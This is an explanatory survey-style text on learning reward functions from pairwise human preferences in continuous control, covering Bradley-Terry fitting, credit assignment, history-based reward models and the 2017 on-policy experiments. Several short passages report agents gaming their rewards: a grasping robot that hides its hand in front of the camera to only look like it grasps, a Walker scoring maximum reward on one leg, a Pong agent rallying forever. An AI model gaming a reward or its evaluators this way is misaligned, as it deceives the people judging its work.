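# Learning reward functions from pairwise human preferences in continuous control

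## The problem and the training loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that scores what it does at each moment. Normally an engineer writes the formula for the reward in advance. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches pairs of short clips of the program's behaviour and says which is better, a model learns a reward that accounts for those choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the program on the learned reward. The idea is best known from chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as a broader category than preference-based reinforcement learning. Much of the method took shape earlier, in continuous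 control, where actions are real-valued vectors, such as the torques at a robot's joints, rather than choices from a short list.

### A robot that should do a backflip

Hopper is a simulated robot with a single leg and three motorised joints, and it moves only within a vertical plane. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI wanted it to do backflips, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes two ways of getting there. One was to write a reward by hand. That took two hours and produced this:

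$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

Here $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $p$ is the sum over the joints of each joint's push times its speed, and $b$ is the speed of any backward drift. The terms are guesses about what tends to accompany a good flip, and none of them covers landing on the foot. Hopper learned to flip with this formula, but OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip it learned from human preferences, for which a person made about 900 choices between pairs of clips in less than an hour.

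A robot rewarded with one point per completed backflip would have nothing to learn from, because it starts out moving at random and will practically never complete one. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that a reward designer has to consider the progress of learning as well as the final behaviour. Extra terms that help the robot learn can spoil the final behaviour, and even a standard reward may have a loophole. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged robot called Walker on its benchmark's own reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they used 200 human choices instead, it learned a gait that used both legs.

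The other usual way around the problem is to learn from demonstrations. Imitation learning copies a demonstrated behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from it. But somebody has to produce the demonstration, which for Hopper means controlling three joints at once, many times a second, in a body quite unlike a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that even a good demonstration generally leaves the reward underdetermined, and that the learner then struggles to outperform the demonstrator.

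Judging is easier than either, but a judge can only go by what the clips show. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot meant to grasp objects learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it was grasping. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

### States, policies and rewards

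At each time step the learner receives a state $s$, which for Hopper is a list of numbers giving its height, joint angles and velocities. It responds with an action $a$, here three torques. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written $\pi$ and usually a neural network; it may pick an action outright or give a probability distribution over actions. The simulator then computes the next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning it also supplies a reward $r(s,a)$, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the return being the discounted sum of rewards along a run:

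$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. A value function predicts the return. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards if the learner follows $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$. Value functions matter because the benefit of an action often comes later. For example, Hopper gets no reward for crouching itself, but it has to crouch before it can jump.

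Preference-based learning takes away $r$ and puts a teacher in its place, who may be a person or a program. A segment is a short clip of behaviour recorded as a sequence of states and actions,

$$\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}, a_{k-1}),$$

and a query is one pair of segments shown to the teacher. The reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ is the function, again usually a neural network, that researchers fit to the teacher's answers. It gives a number for every state and action, including the great majority that no teacher ever judged, and this is what makes the method affordable.

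Reinforcement learning algorithms also differ in what data they train on. On-policy learning updates the policy only with data from the current policy, then discards that data. Off-policy learning stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Kaufmann and colleagues describe on-policy learning as usually more stable and off-policy learning as more data-efficient. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, with no new interaction with the environment.

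### The loop

Most later work follows the loop that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In the Hopper task, for example, a simulated robot starts with a random policy and mostly falls over. The program records these attempts, cuts one- to two-second clips from them and shows a human teacher two at a time. The teacher can choose either clip, call a tie, or say that the two can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair.

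The program then fits the reward model so that the segment the teacher preferred tends to get the higher total when $\hat r$ is summed over each segment. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy as usual, with $\hat r$ in place of a real reward. Hopper can practise for a long time on a handful of answers. As its behaviour changes, the program cuts new segments and asks the teacher to compare them. Early on, the teacher may be choosing between two kinds of fall, and later between a flip that lands and one that does not.

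Repeating the training loop matters because a better policy reaches states that the reward model has never evaluated. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes what happened in the video game Pong when the feedback stopped early. The reward model overestimated the reward in unfamiliar situations, and the learner learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely instead of winning the point.

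In the version by Christiano and colleagues, acting, asking for preferences and fitting the reward model run in parallel, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. This affects off-policy learners most, because their replay buffers fill up with rewards from earlier versions of the model. Relabelling fixes this by recomputing the stored rewards whenever the reward model changes. Anyone building such a system therefore has to decide how to fit the reward, how to train the policy on it, whether to relabel stored experience, and which pairs to show to people.

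### Two budgets, and what to measure

Learning the backflip took about 900 queries and, by OpenAI's count, about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds per clip, the length Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, 900 pairs come to 45 minutes of footage, or roughly one per cent of the robot's experience. The queries take a person's time, while the environment steps take computing. Computing is inexpensive as long as the simulator runs faster than real time, but a physical robot would need the full 70 hours and would wear out its joints. Even in simulation, the cost of computing is not negligible. For their video-game experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated a day's computing at about $25 and the labour for 5,000 labels at about $36, at the US minimum wage.

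Feedback efficiency is how few queries a method needs to reach a given performance, and sample efficiency is how few environment steps it needs. Writers sometimes confuse the two terms. In OpenAI's account of the backflip, for example, the "sample efficiency" being praised refers to the 900 human answers. Lee and colleagues argue in *PEBBLE* that an algorithm that wastes environment steps also ends up wasting human answers. But a method can also use extra environment steps to reduce the number of queries it needs. PEBBLE lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before the teacher answers any queries, so that the first clips are worth comparing.

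Efficiency says nothing about where a method ends up. For that there is asymptotic performance, the level at which performance settles when training continues for long enough. The usual reference level is the true-reward baseline, which is the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the task's real reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, report the ratio of the two:

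$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return when learning from preferences}}{\text{average return when learning from the true reward}}$$

They then vary the number of queries allowed and see how the ratio changes, which gives a measure of feedback efficiency.

The ratio depends on the algorithm used for comparison. A method that reaches 0.9 of a much stronger algorithm's performance may produce a better robot than one that scores 1.0 by matching a weak algorithm. The ratio can also exceed 1.0. With 1,400 answers from a program that knew the true reward, the method of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better than reinforcement learning on that reward itself. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. A reviewer on NIPS's page for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) objected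 that the answers hold only part of the information in the true reward, so learning from them ought to do strictly worse. The shaping explanation is plausible, but a better final score does not by itself establish it.

### Test suites and scripted teachers

The experiments use a small set of shared tasks. The software library OpenAI Gym includes a set of tasks for the physics simulator MuJoCo. Most involve locomotion, and Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant all have to move forward. The DeepMind Control Suite has similar bodies, and preference researchers often use its running cheetah, walking biped and walking quadruped. In Meta-World, a robot arm does things such as press a button or sweep an object into a hole, and papers usually report its success rate rather than its return. For offline learning, researchers use D4RL, a public collection of recorded datasets, many of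 them from the MuJoCo robots.

In Gym, an episode normally ends when the robot falls over, and a learner can infer from this alone that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced these early endings with a penalty, which the learner had to discover through the teacher's answers. They also removed the penalties on large torques, because a person watching a video cannot see torque.

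In most of these experiments no person watches anything. A scripted teacher is a program that answers queries from the task's known reward, which the learner never receives. In its simplest form it prefers $\sigma^1$ to $\sigma^2$ whenever

$$\sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t).$$

Researchers use scripted answers based on a known reward instead of human answers mostly to save labour. The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per query. Researchers commonly average ten training runs for each curve on a graph, and at 1,400 queries a run, one person would need twelve to nineteen hours to answer the queries for one method on one task. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs on the robot tasks with scripted answers, but did only one run with human answers. A known reward also lets researchers score the final result exactly, rather than judge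 it by watching videos.

A scripted teacher requires a written reward, so it cannot be used on the tasks that motivate the method, such as the backflip, which had none. The precise numbers in this field therefore come largely from tasks that did not need a human teacher. For tasks that did, the evidence is a modest number of demonstrations, often with the researchers themselves answering the queries. The simplest scripted teacher also never makes mistakes, though the B-Pref benchmark adds teachers that do.

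### Before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues credit the setting to two groups that arrived at it independently in 2011. One, in France, worked on swarm robotics, in which many small robots work toward a shared goal. Nobody could say what reward an individual robot should get, simulators were slow and inaccurate, and an expert could hardly demonstrate how a swarm robot should behave. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) asked the expert only to rank the robot's demonstrations. Their program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each demonstration by the share of time it spent in each cluster, and fitted a weighted sum of those shares to the rankings. An evolutionary search then proposed the next policy to show. Because every ranking required the expert to watch a whole demonstration, the group limited itself to between a few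 dozen and a couple of hundred rankings.

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) introduced *APRIL*, which chose each new demonstration by estimating how much the expert's judgment of it would help. On two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting the dose in a simulated cancer treatment, it matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings, although the latter started with an expert trajectory. A program again stood in for the expert, and the policies were small networks with 37 and 397 weights.

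The second group, Weiwei Cheng and coauthors in Germany, ranked the actions available in a given state using simulated trial runs, without a human expert. In 2012 this line of work led to a general framework that requires only a partial order over behaviours, so two behaviours may be incomparable, as when one treatment shrinks a tumour further and another is less toxic.

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) already used short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They showed an expert pairs of runs that began in the same state and often lasted only ten time steps. They assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind and preferred whichever run came closer to it, and they used Bayesian inference to infer which policies fitted the answers. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 well-chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. But the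 method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and the expert was again a program.

The main change in 2017 was scale. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sums with neural networks and went from about four degrees of freedom to dozens. They also dropped the requirement of a common starting state, and they paid contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm to make the comparisons. Short clips let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as the whole-trajectory experiments for less than ten times the human time. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Two of the three NIPS reviewers thought the algorithm was close to earlier work, and one called the contribution "rather incremental". That seems a fair description of the algorithm,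 and Christiano and colleagues present scale as their main contribution.

### Four families

Methods developed from this work fall into four families. On-policy methods train the policy only on newly collected behaviour, so no outdated rewards remain when the reward model changes. Off-policy methods keep past experience in a replay buffer and relabel it each time the reward model changes. Offline methods fit a reward model to comparisons between recorded segments and train the policy on a fixed dataset. Methods in the fourth family have no separate reward model and fit the policy, or a value function that determines the policy, directly to the teacher's choices.

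## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

On-policy, off-policy and offline methods all have to fit a reward model to the teacher's choices. Nearly all of them use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It works much like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues similarly use the difference between two segments' total rewards to estimate the chance that a person prefers one to the other.

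### From summed rewards to a probability

The score of a segment is the sum of the rewards that the model gives to its $k$ steps:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

The sum has no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the teacher doesn't mind whether something good happens early or late in the clip. In the Bradley–Terry model each option has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing it is its share of the combined strength. Scores can be negative, so the strength of a segment is $e^{\hat R(\sigma)}$, which is always positive:

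$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}$ gives the second form, a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first segment's score rises further above the second's.

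Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ so that these probabilities agree with the teacher's answers. Write $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the teacher preferred the first segment, the reverse if the teacher preferred the second, and 0.5 for both in a tie. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over all queries:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

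This is the standard loss for training a two-way classifier. Unusually, reinforcement learning then uses only the function $\hat r$ inside the classifier.

Suppose the two segments have scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the teacher chooses the first is 0.731. The loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$ if the teacher chooses the first and 1.313 if the teacher chooses the second. A tie gives the average of the two losses, 0.813. The loss from a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, so training on ties moves the two scores closer together.

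People also make mistakes unrelated to how close the segments are, such as pressing the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random, which changes a predicted probability of 0.731 to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.708$. This adjustment matters when the scores are far apart. If the model puts one segment 10 points ahead and the teacher picks the other, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, and one such mistake can distort the whole fit. With the 10% assumption, the predicted probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss from a single answer is at most 3.0.

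### Scale, and the use of inconsistent answers

Doubling every reward in the example gives scores of 4.0 and 2.0, which raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881 but leaves the order of the segments unchanged. The original rewards fit best if a teacher picks the better segment in 73% of such pairs, and the doubled rewards fit best if the teacher picks it in 88%. The teacher's inconsistency therefore gives information about how large the rewards are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this. Given unlimited answers, choices with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the relative sizes of rewards, while error-free choices reveal only an order.

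Knowing the order in which a teacher ranks outcomes is sometimes not enough to choose the best action. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, but a teacher who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11. In theory, a noisy teacher's answers would distinguish the two prizes, because the error rate depends on the size of the prize. In practice, the errors might be too rare to measure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the teacher would choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 8,000 queries when the prize is 9 and once in 60,000 when it is 11.

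The simplest scripted teacher never makes mistakes, so its answers don't determine the scale of the rewards. Once a model ranks every pair correctly, multiplying all its rewards by ten lowers the loss further, however large they already are. This doesn't change which policy is best, but it disrupts the reinforcement learning algorithm, whose settings suit rewards of a certain size, so researchers fix the scale by other means.

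### A constant that cancels

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step raises the score of every $k$-step segment by $ck$. The difference between the scores of two such segments stays the same, and so does the loss, so no number of comparisons between segments of equal length can determine $c$. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every possible run then gains the same amount.

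If episodes can end early, the constant added to each step's reward can change which policy is best. In a maze studied by Knox and colleagues, the learner gets −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to each step makes the reward +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal for as long as possible. If a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, positive rewards at every step encourage it to stay upright, whereas negative ones make falling immediately the best policy. Knox and colleagues found that, without a fix, reward models based on summed rewards performed catastrophically in mazes of this kind, whether the preferences were human or synthetic.

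The usual remedy is to make all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did when they replaced early endings with penalties. This also makes tests a better measure of what a method has learned. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for reward learning, a learner can solve CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole until it falls, by getting only the sign of the reward right. A method whose rewards happen to start out positive will therefore do well on CartPole without learning anything from the teacher. By default, the library does not run preference-based training on tasks whose episodes vary in length.

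Comparing segments of different lengths would also help, because the constant then changes the difference between their scores. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, but their proof allows comparisons between segments of any length, even between a single step and an empty segment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a practical version of this idea, in which adding segment pairs that help determine the constant led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset.

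Some ambiguities in the reward are harmless. If a teacher compares only whole runs that begin at the start of the task, the learned reward may still differ from the teacher's by potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, then adds the discounted number of the next state to each step's reward and subtracts the number of the current one. Over a whole run, these changes cancel except at the ends, and the best policy stays the same.

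### Credit within a segment

Suppose the preferred segment in the worked example has ten steps. Its score of 2.0 could come from ten rewards of 0.2, one reward of 2.0 and nine zeros, or rewards of 10 and −8 and eight zeros. All three give the same predicted probability and the same loss. Working out which steps deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem.

The training procedure has no direct way to tell which steps in a segment led the teacher to prefer it. The loss uses a plain sum of the rewards in each segment, so its slope is the same with respect to each step's reward within a segment. In the example, the slope is −0.269 for each step in the preferred segment and +0.269 for each step in the other. If Hopper stumbles and then flips, and the teacher likes the flip, training pushes up the reward for stumbling as strongly as the reward for flipping. Only other comparisons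 can separate the two. Stumbles also appear in segments that the teacher rejects, and because a single network has to score similar steps similarly, those rejections bring the reward for stumbling back down. This requires a good variety of comparisons, which a few hundred may not provide.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik et al., 2026) describes a mismatch between training the reward model on whole segments and then querying it one step at a time during policy training. If the reward is too high at one step and too low at the next, the errors can cancel and leave the segment's score correct, but reinforcement learning will still steer the policy towards the first step and away from the second. *PAWS* avoids this by updating the policy on whole segments.

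Other methods keep per-step rewards and add information about which steps matter. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) estimates how important each step is for predicting what happens later. It divides the segment's predicted score among the steps in proportion to their importance and adds a second loss that pulls each step's reward towards its share. This assumes that important steps deserve more reward, which is doubtful because a fall can be important without deserving more reward. Verma and Metcalf note that importance for prediction is not the same as value.

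*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead weights each step by its similarity to steps in expert demonstrations, and puts the weights directly into the preference loss. On three Meta-World tasks with 100 and 200 queries, this did better than using the same weights to share out the score as Verma and Metcalf do. The paper's explanation is that sharing out the score adds a second loss, which can conflict with the preference loss. Making the weights more equal worsened the results, which suggests that the information about individual steps contributed to the performance. The method needs expert demonstrations, which may not exist for a behavior like Hopper's backflip.

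### Making the fit reliable

A neural network can closely fit a few hundred human answers and still be wrong about most of the behaviour they don't cover. Christiano and colleagues therefore took several precautions against overfitting their network, which had two layers of 64 units. A much simpler model would have been enough for their robot tasks, where the true rewards were all quadratic, but they wanted the same method to work for tasks such as the backflip.

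Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks and averaged their outputs. Where the answers don't determine the reward, the networks tend to make different errors, and averaging partly cancels them. Their disagreement can also help choose the next queries. To make the networks differ more, each one trained on its own bootstrap sample, a set of answers as large as the original but drawn from it at random with replacement, so some answers repeat and others are left out. On average, such a sample misses a fraction $1/e$ of the answers, or about 37%. Christiano and colleagues held out the same fraction for each network as a validation set, to check how well it predicts answers it has not trained on. With 700 answers, that leaves about 440 for training and 260 for checking.

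Christiano and colleagues used the validation set to tune $\ell_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large network weights that favours smoother reward functions. They adjusted the penalty to keep the validation loss 10 to 50% above the training loss. A wider gap means that the network is memorising answers, so the penalty goes up. A narrower gap suggests that the penalty is preventing the network from learning all it could from the answers, so the penalty comes down. Adjusting the penalty is useful when answers keep arriving during training, because the right penalty for 50 answers is unlikely to be right for 700.

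Before averaging, they rescaled each network's rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise, a network with large rewards would dominate the average. Rescaling also keeps the rewards at a size that suits the reinforcement learning algorithm each time the model changes. The zero mean is arbitrary, since comparisons don't determine what constant to add to every reward, and it is safe only because the episodes have a fixed length.

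In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues also used three networks, each with three layers of 256 units, but passed the output through a tanh function to make reward learning more stable. Tanh keeps each reward between −1 and 1, so rewards can't grow indefinitely, as they otherwise could with an error-free scripted teacher. But it also limits the difference in reward between any two steps to 2, so the model may undervalue a brief event that matters far more than everything around it.

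### Clips or single steps, comparisons or scores

Christiano and colleagues tested several of their choices by removing them one at a time, using 700 answers from a scripted teacher on each robot task and averaging five runs. One test replaced the clips, 15 to 60 steps long, with single steps. Performance changed greatly, and they concluded that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. They also found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Lee and colleagues also found that longer segments worked better than single steps on a walking four-legged robot. Their standard segments were 50 steps long for locomotion and 10 for Meta-World.

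Lee and colleagues suggest that longer segments help by providing more context. This makes sense for a person, who can't tell from a single frame whether Hopper is moving up or down. But context can't explain the results of these tests if a program answered the queries, because a scripted teacher adds up exact rewards and needs no context, and a per-step reward model can't use any. A more likely reason is that longer segments cover more behavior per query. A query with two 50-step segments covers 100 state-action pairs, while a single-step query covers two. Comparing sums also gives some information about the size of rewards, even when the teacher makes no errors. For instance, it can show that two moderately good steps are worth more than one very good step and one poor one.

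Longer segments take longer to watch, and each answer covers more steps, which makes credit assignment harder. This fits the finding that the benefit per frame declines as segments get longer.

Another of the 2017 tests replaced comparisons with exact scores. The scripted teacher reported the total reward of each segment, and the model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. Predicting comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though an exact total holds more information than the result of a comparison. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies so much. A squared error depends mostly on the largest numbers, so the model may neglect small differences that matter for learning. In their video-game experiments, where they clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither method was consistently better. The robot-task result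 is therefore more evidence that unevenly sized numbers are hard to fit than that comparisons are generally superior, and a better-scaled regression might have closed the gap. Christiano and colleagues also found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is a separate reason to prefer comparisons with human teachers.

### Rewards that depend on history

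The reward so far has depended only on the current state and action, which is not enough for some tasks. A Hopper that should do a double backflip passes through the same positions in its first and second rotations, so a per-step reward can't depend on whether it has already turned once. People may also give some moments in a clip more weight than others. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips by summed reward, and propose a model based on regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available.

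Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, kept the Bradley–Terry formula but changed the score that goes into it:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

Here $H$ is the segment length. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment up to step $t$, while the importance weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes the rewards and weights in two stages.

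The first stage turns each state and each action into a vector, adds information about its position in the segment, and passes the vectors through a causal transformer. "Causal" means that the output $x_t$ for step $t$ can draw on earlier steps but not on later ones. The second stage, the preference attention layer, derives three things from each $x_t$: a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a single number, which is the reward $\hat r_t$. (The query vector has nothing to do with a query to the teacher.) The layer compares the query vector of each step with the key vectors of all the steps and turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The importance of step $t$ is the average weight it receives:

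$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \text{softmax}\big(\langle q_i, k_1 \rangle, \ldots, \langle q_i, k_H \rangle\big)_t$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Because the importance weights add up to 1, the score is a weighted average of rewards rather than a sum. The network trains on the same cross-entropy loss as before, and nobody labels the important moments. In two example clips from a maze task, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped onto its back.

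During policy training, the program feeds the latest $H$ steps into the network and uses $\hat r_t$ as the reward for the current step, without its importance weight. If a step's weight is close to zero, its reward hardly affects the fit and could be almost anything, yet policy training counts it in full. Kim and colleagues mention using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work.

They tested the method on recorded datasets with an offline algorithm. They answered the queries themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset, and compared 100-step segments lasting three seconds. Each row of the table averages results over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset. For the maze and locomotion tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100; for the robot arm, the numbers are percentage success rates. The LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, also gives rewards that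 depend on history but weights all steps equally.

| Tasks | Per-step network | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The maze results are the most convincing. Most of the average gain on locomotion comes from one Hopper dataset, on which the per-step network scored 11.6, with very large differences between runs, and Preference Transformer scored 84.5. On the two Walker datasets their scores were almost the same. With a scripted teacher, the average advantage on locomotion and on the robot arm shrank to less than one point. This could be because human answers depend on history in ways that a program adding up per-step rewards does not reproduce. But that can't be the full explanation, because Preference Transformer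 also led in the maze with a scripted teacher, by 50.0 to 26.3. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history gives a better-shaped reward.

The policy still received only the current state. When Kim and colleagues gave it some information about the past, average scores fell to 37.8 in the maze and 76.9 on locomotion. They suspect that the offline algorithm's settings did not suit the change. The double backflip shows the benefit of history more directly. In a separate experiment, where Hopper kept training between rounds of feedback, it learned the double flip from 300 human answers with the history-based reward but failed to learn it with a per-step reward.

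Later work has mostly made the network more elaborate. PrefMMT (2025) processes states and actions as two separate sequences before combining them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the part that combines them with four parallel versions, called experts, and a small network that weights each expert's contribution to the reward for a given segment. The idea is that annotators judge by different standards, such as speed or smoothness, and that a single model would average them. On six locomotion datasets with crowdsourced labels, the per-step network averaged 60.7, PrefMMT 77.4 and PrefMoE 84.3. On one large-maze dataset, the scores were 6.4, 36.8 and 44.8.

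The more complex models don't always perform better. In a task where a robot arm closes a window, the per-step network succeeded 75.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for PrefMMT and 73.8% for PrefMoE. These differences are well within the variation between runs. Yuan and colleagues describe the motion as fully stereotyped, so a model gains little from seeing earlier steps. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. On the same large-maze dataset, the per-step network scored 6.4 in Yuan and colleagues' study and 24.3 in Kim and colleagues' study, which used a different set of human labels.

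## On-policy algorithms: learning only from fresh experience

The reward model changes whenever new answers arrive, while the policy is still learning from it. Christiano and colleagues handled this with on-policy learning, which discards outdated rewards along with the old data. This method needs many environment steps, but collecting them is much faster than in 2017 because one graphics card can now simulate thousands of robots at once.

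### Three processes running at once

The 2017 program trains the policy, queries the teacher and refits the reward model in parallel, without any process waiting for the others. The simulated robot therefore keeps training on the latest version of $\hat r$ while a person is still looking at older clips.

On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from a policy with random weights, before any training. In a run with 700 queries, the teacher therefore starts with 175 pairs of clips of a robot flailing about. After that, the program asks at a rate proportional to

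$$\frac{2 \times 10^6}{T + 2 \times 10^6},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far. The rate halves by 2 million steps and falls to a quarter by 6 million. The early answers give the policy something sensible to aim at, and the later ones correct the reward model in states that the robot has only just reached. Human teachers followed the schedule only roughly, because they worked at uneven speeds.

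### Why a changing reward favours policy gradients

For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. The policy gives a probability distribution over actions, and the algorithm makes actions that turned out well more likely. It judges them by their advantage, meaning how much better things went after the action than the value function had predicted. A common estimate, with the learned reward in place of a real one, is

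$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \left[\hat r_{t+l} + \gamma V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\right].$$

Each bracket is a surprise: the reward just received plus the value predicted afterwards, minus the value predicted before. The setting $\lambda$ controls how quickly later surprises fade. With the 2017 values, $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\lambda = 0.97$, a surprise 20 steps later still counts for about half. The algorithm then moves the policy's weights in the direction

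$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \hat A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The average is correct only if the $N$ actions came from the current policy. Once the policy has moved, the batch describes a robot that no longer exists, so the algorithm throws it away and collects another. TRPO also limits how far one update can change the action probabilities. Without a limit, a noisy batch could wreck a working gait, and the next batch would then consist mostly of falls.

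Suppose fifty new answers lead the reward model to score crouching more highly. The next batch uses the new scores, so the advantages change at once. Only the value function still reflects the old reward, and the fresh data correct it too. With $\lambda$ close to 1, the advantage estimates also depend more on the fresh rewards than on the value function's predictions. An off-policy learner's stored experience would still carry the old scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy-gradient methods, which had already worked with a changing reward in imitation learning. The choice was reasonable, but they didn't test it against an off-policy learner.

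They changed only one of TRPO's usual settings, the entropy bonus, which is a small extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. A policy normally becomes less random as it learns, and TRPO relies on its limited step size to stop this from happening too soon. If the reward then changes, the policy may no longer be trying the actions that now earn more reward, and it has no stored experience of them either. The bonus was 0.01 on every robot task except Swimmer, where it was 0.001. Normalising the rewards kept them on the same scale each time the reward model changed.

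Discarding data wastes simulator steps, but the teacher's comparisons stay in the dataset, and every later version of the reward model trains on them. The link that Lee and colleagues draw between wasted steps and wasted answers is therefore indirect. A policy that improves slowly produces mediocre behaviour for longer, and if queries come at fixed step intervals, the teacher compares more mediocre clips. Running many more steps between queries can largely avoid this.

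### The experiments of 2017

The eight MuJoCo tasks were Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah, Ant, Swimmer, reaching for a target with an arm, balancing a single pendulum, and balancing a double pendulum. Contractors answered 700 queries per task after reading a short description of what counts as good. For Hopper, they were to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. On the reaching task and Half-Cheetah, one of the researchers answered the queries instead because time was short. For comparison, a scripted teacher answered 350, 700 or 1,400 queries, and TRPO was also trained on the true reward.

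With 700 answers, the method nearly matched the true-reward baseline on all eight tasks, although training was less stable and varied more. Christiano and colleagues needed 1,400 scripted answers to get the slight lead over the baseline mentioned earlier. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient.

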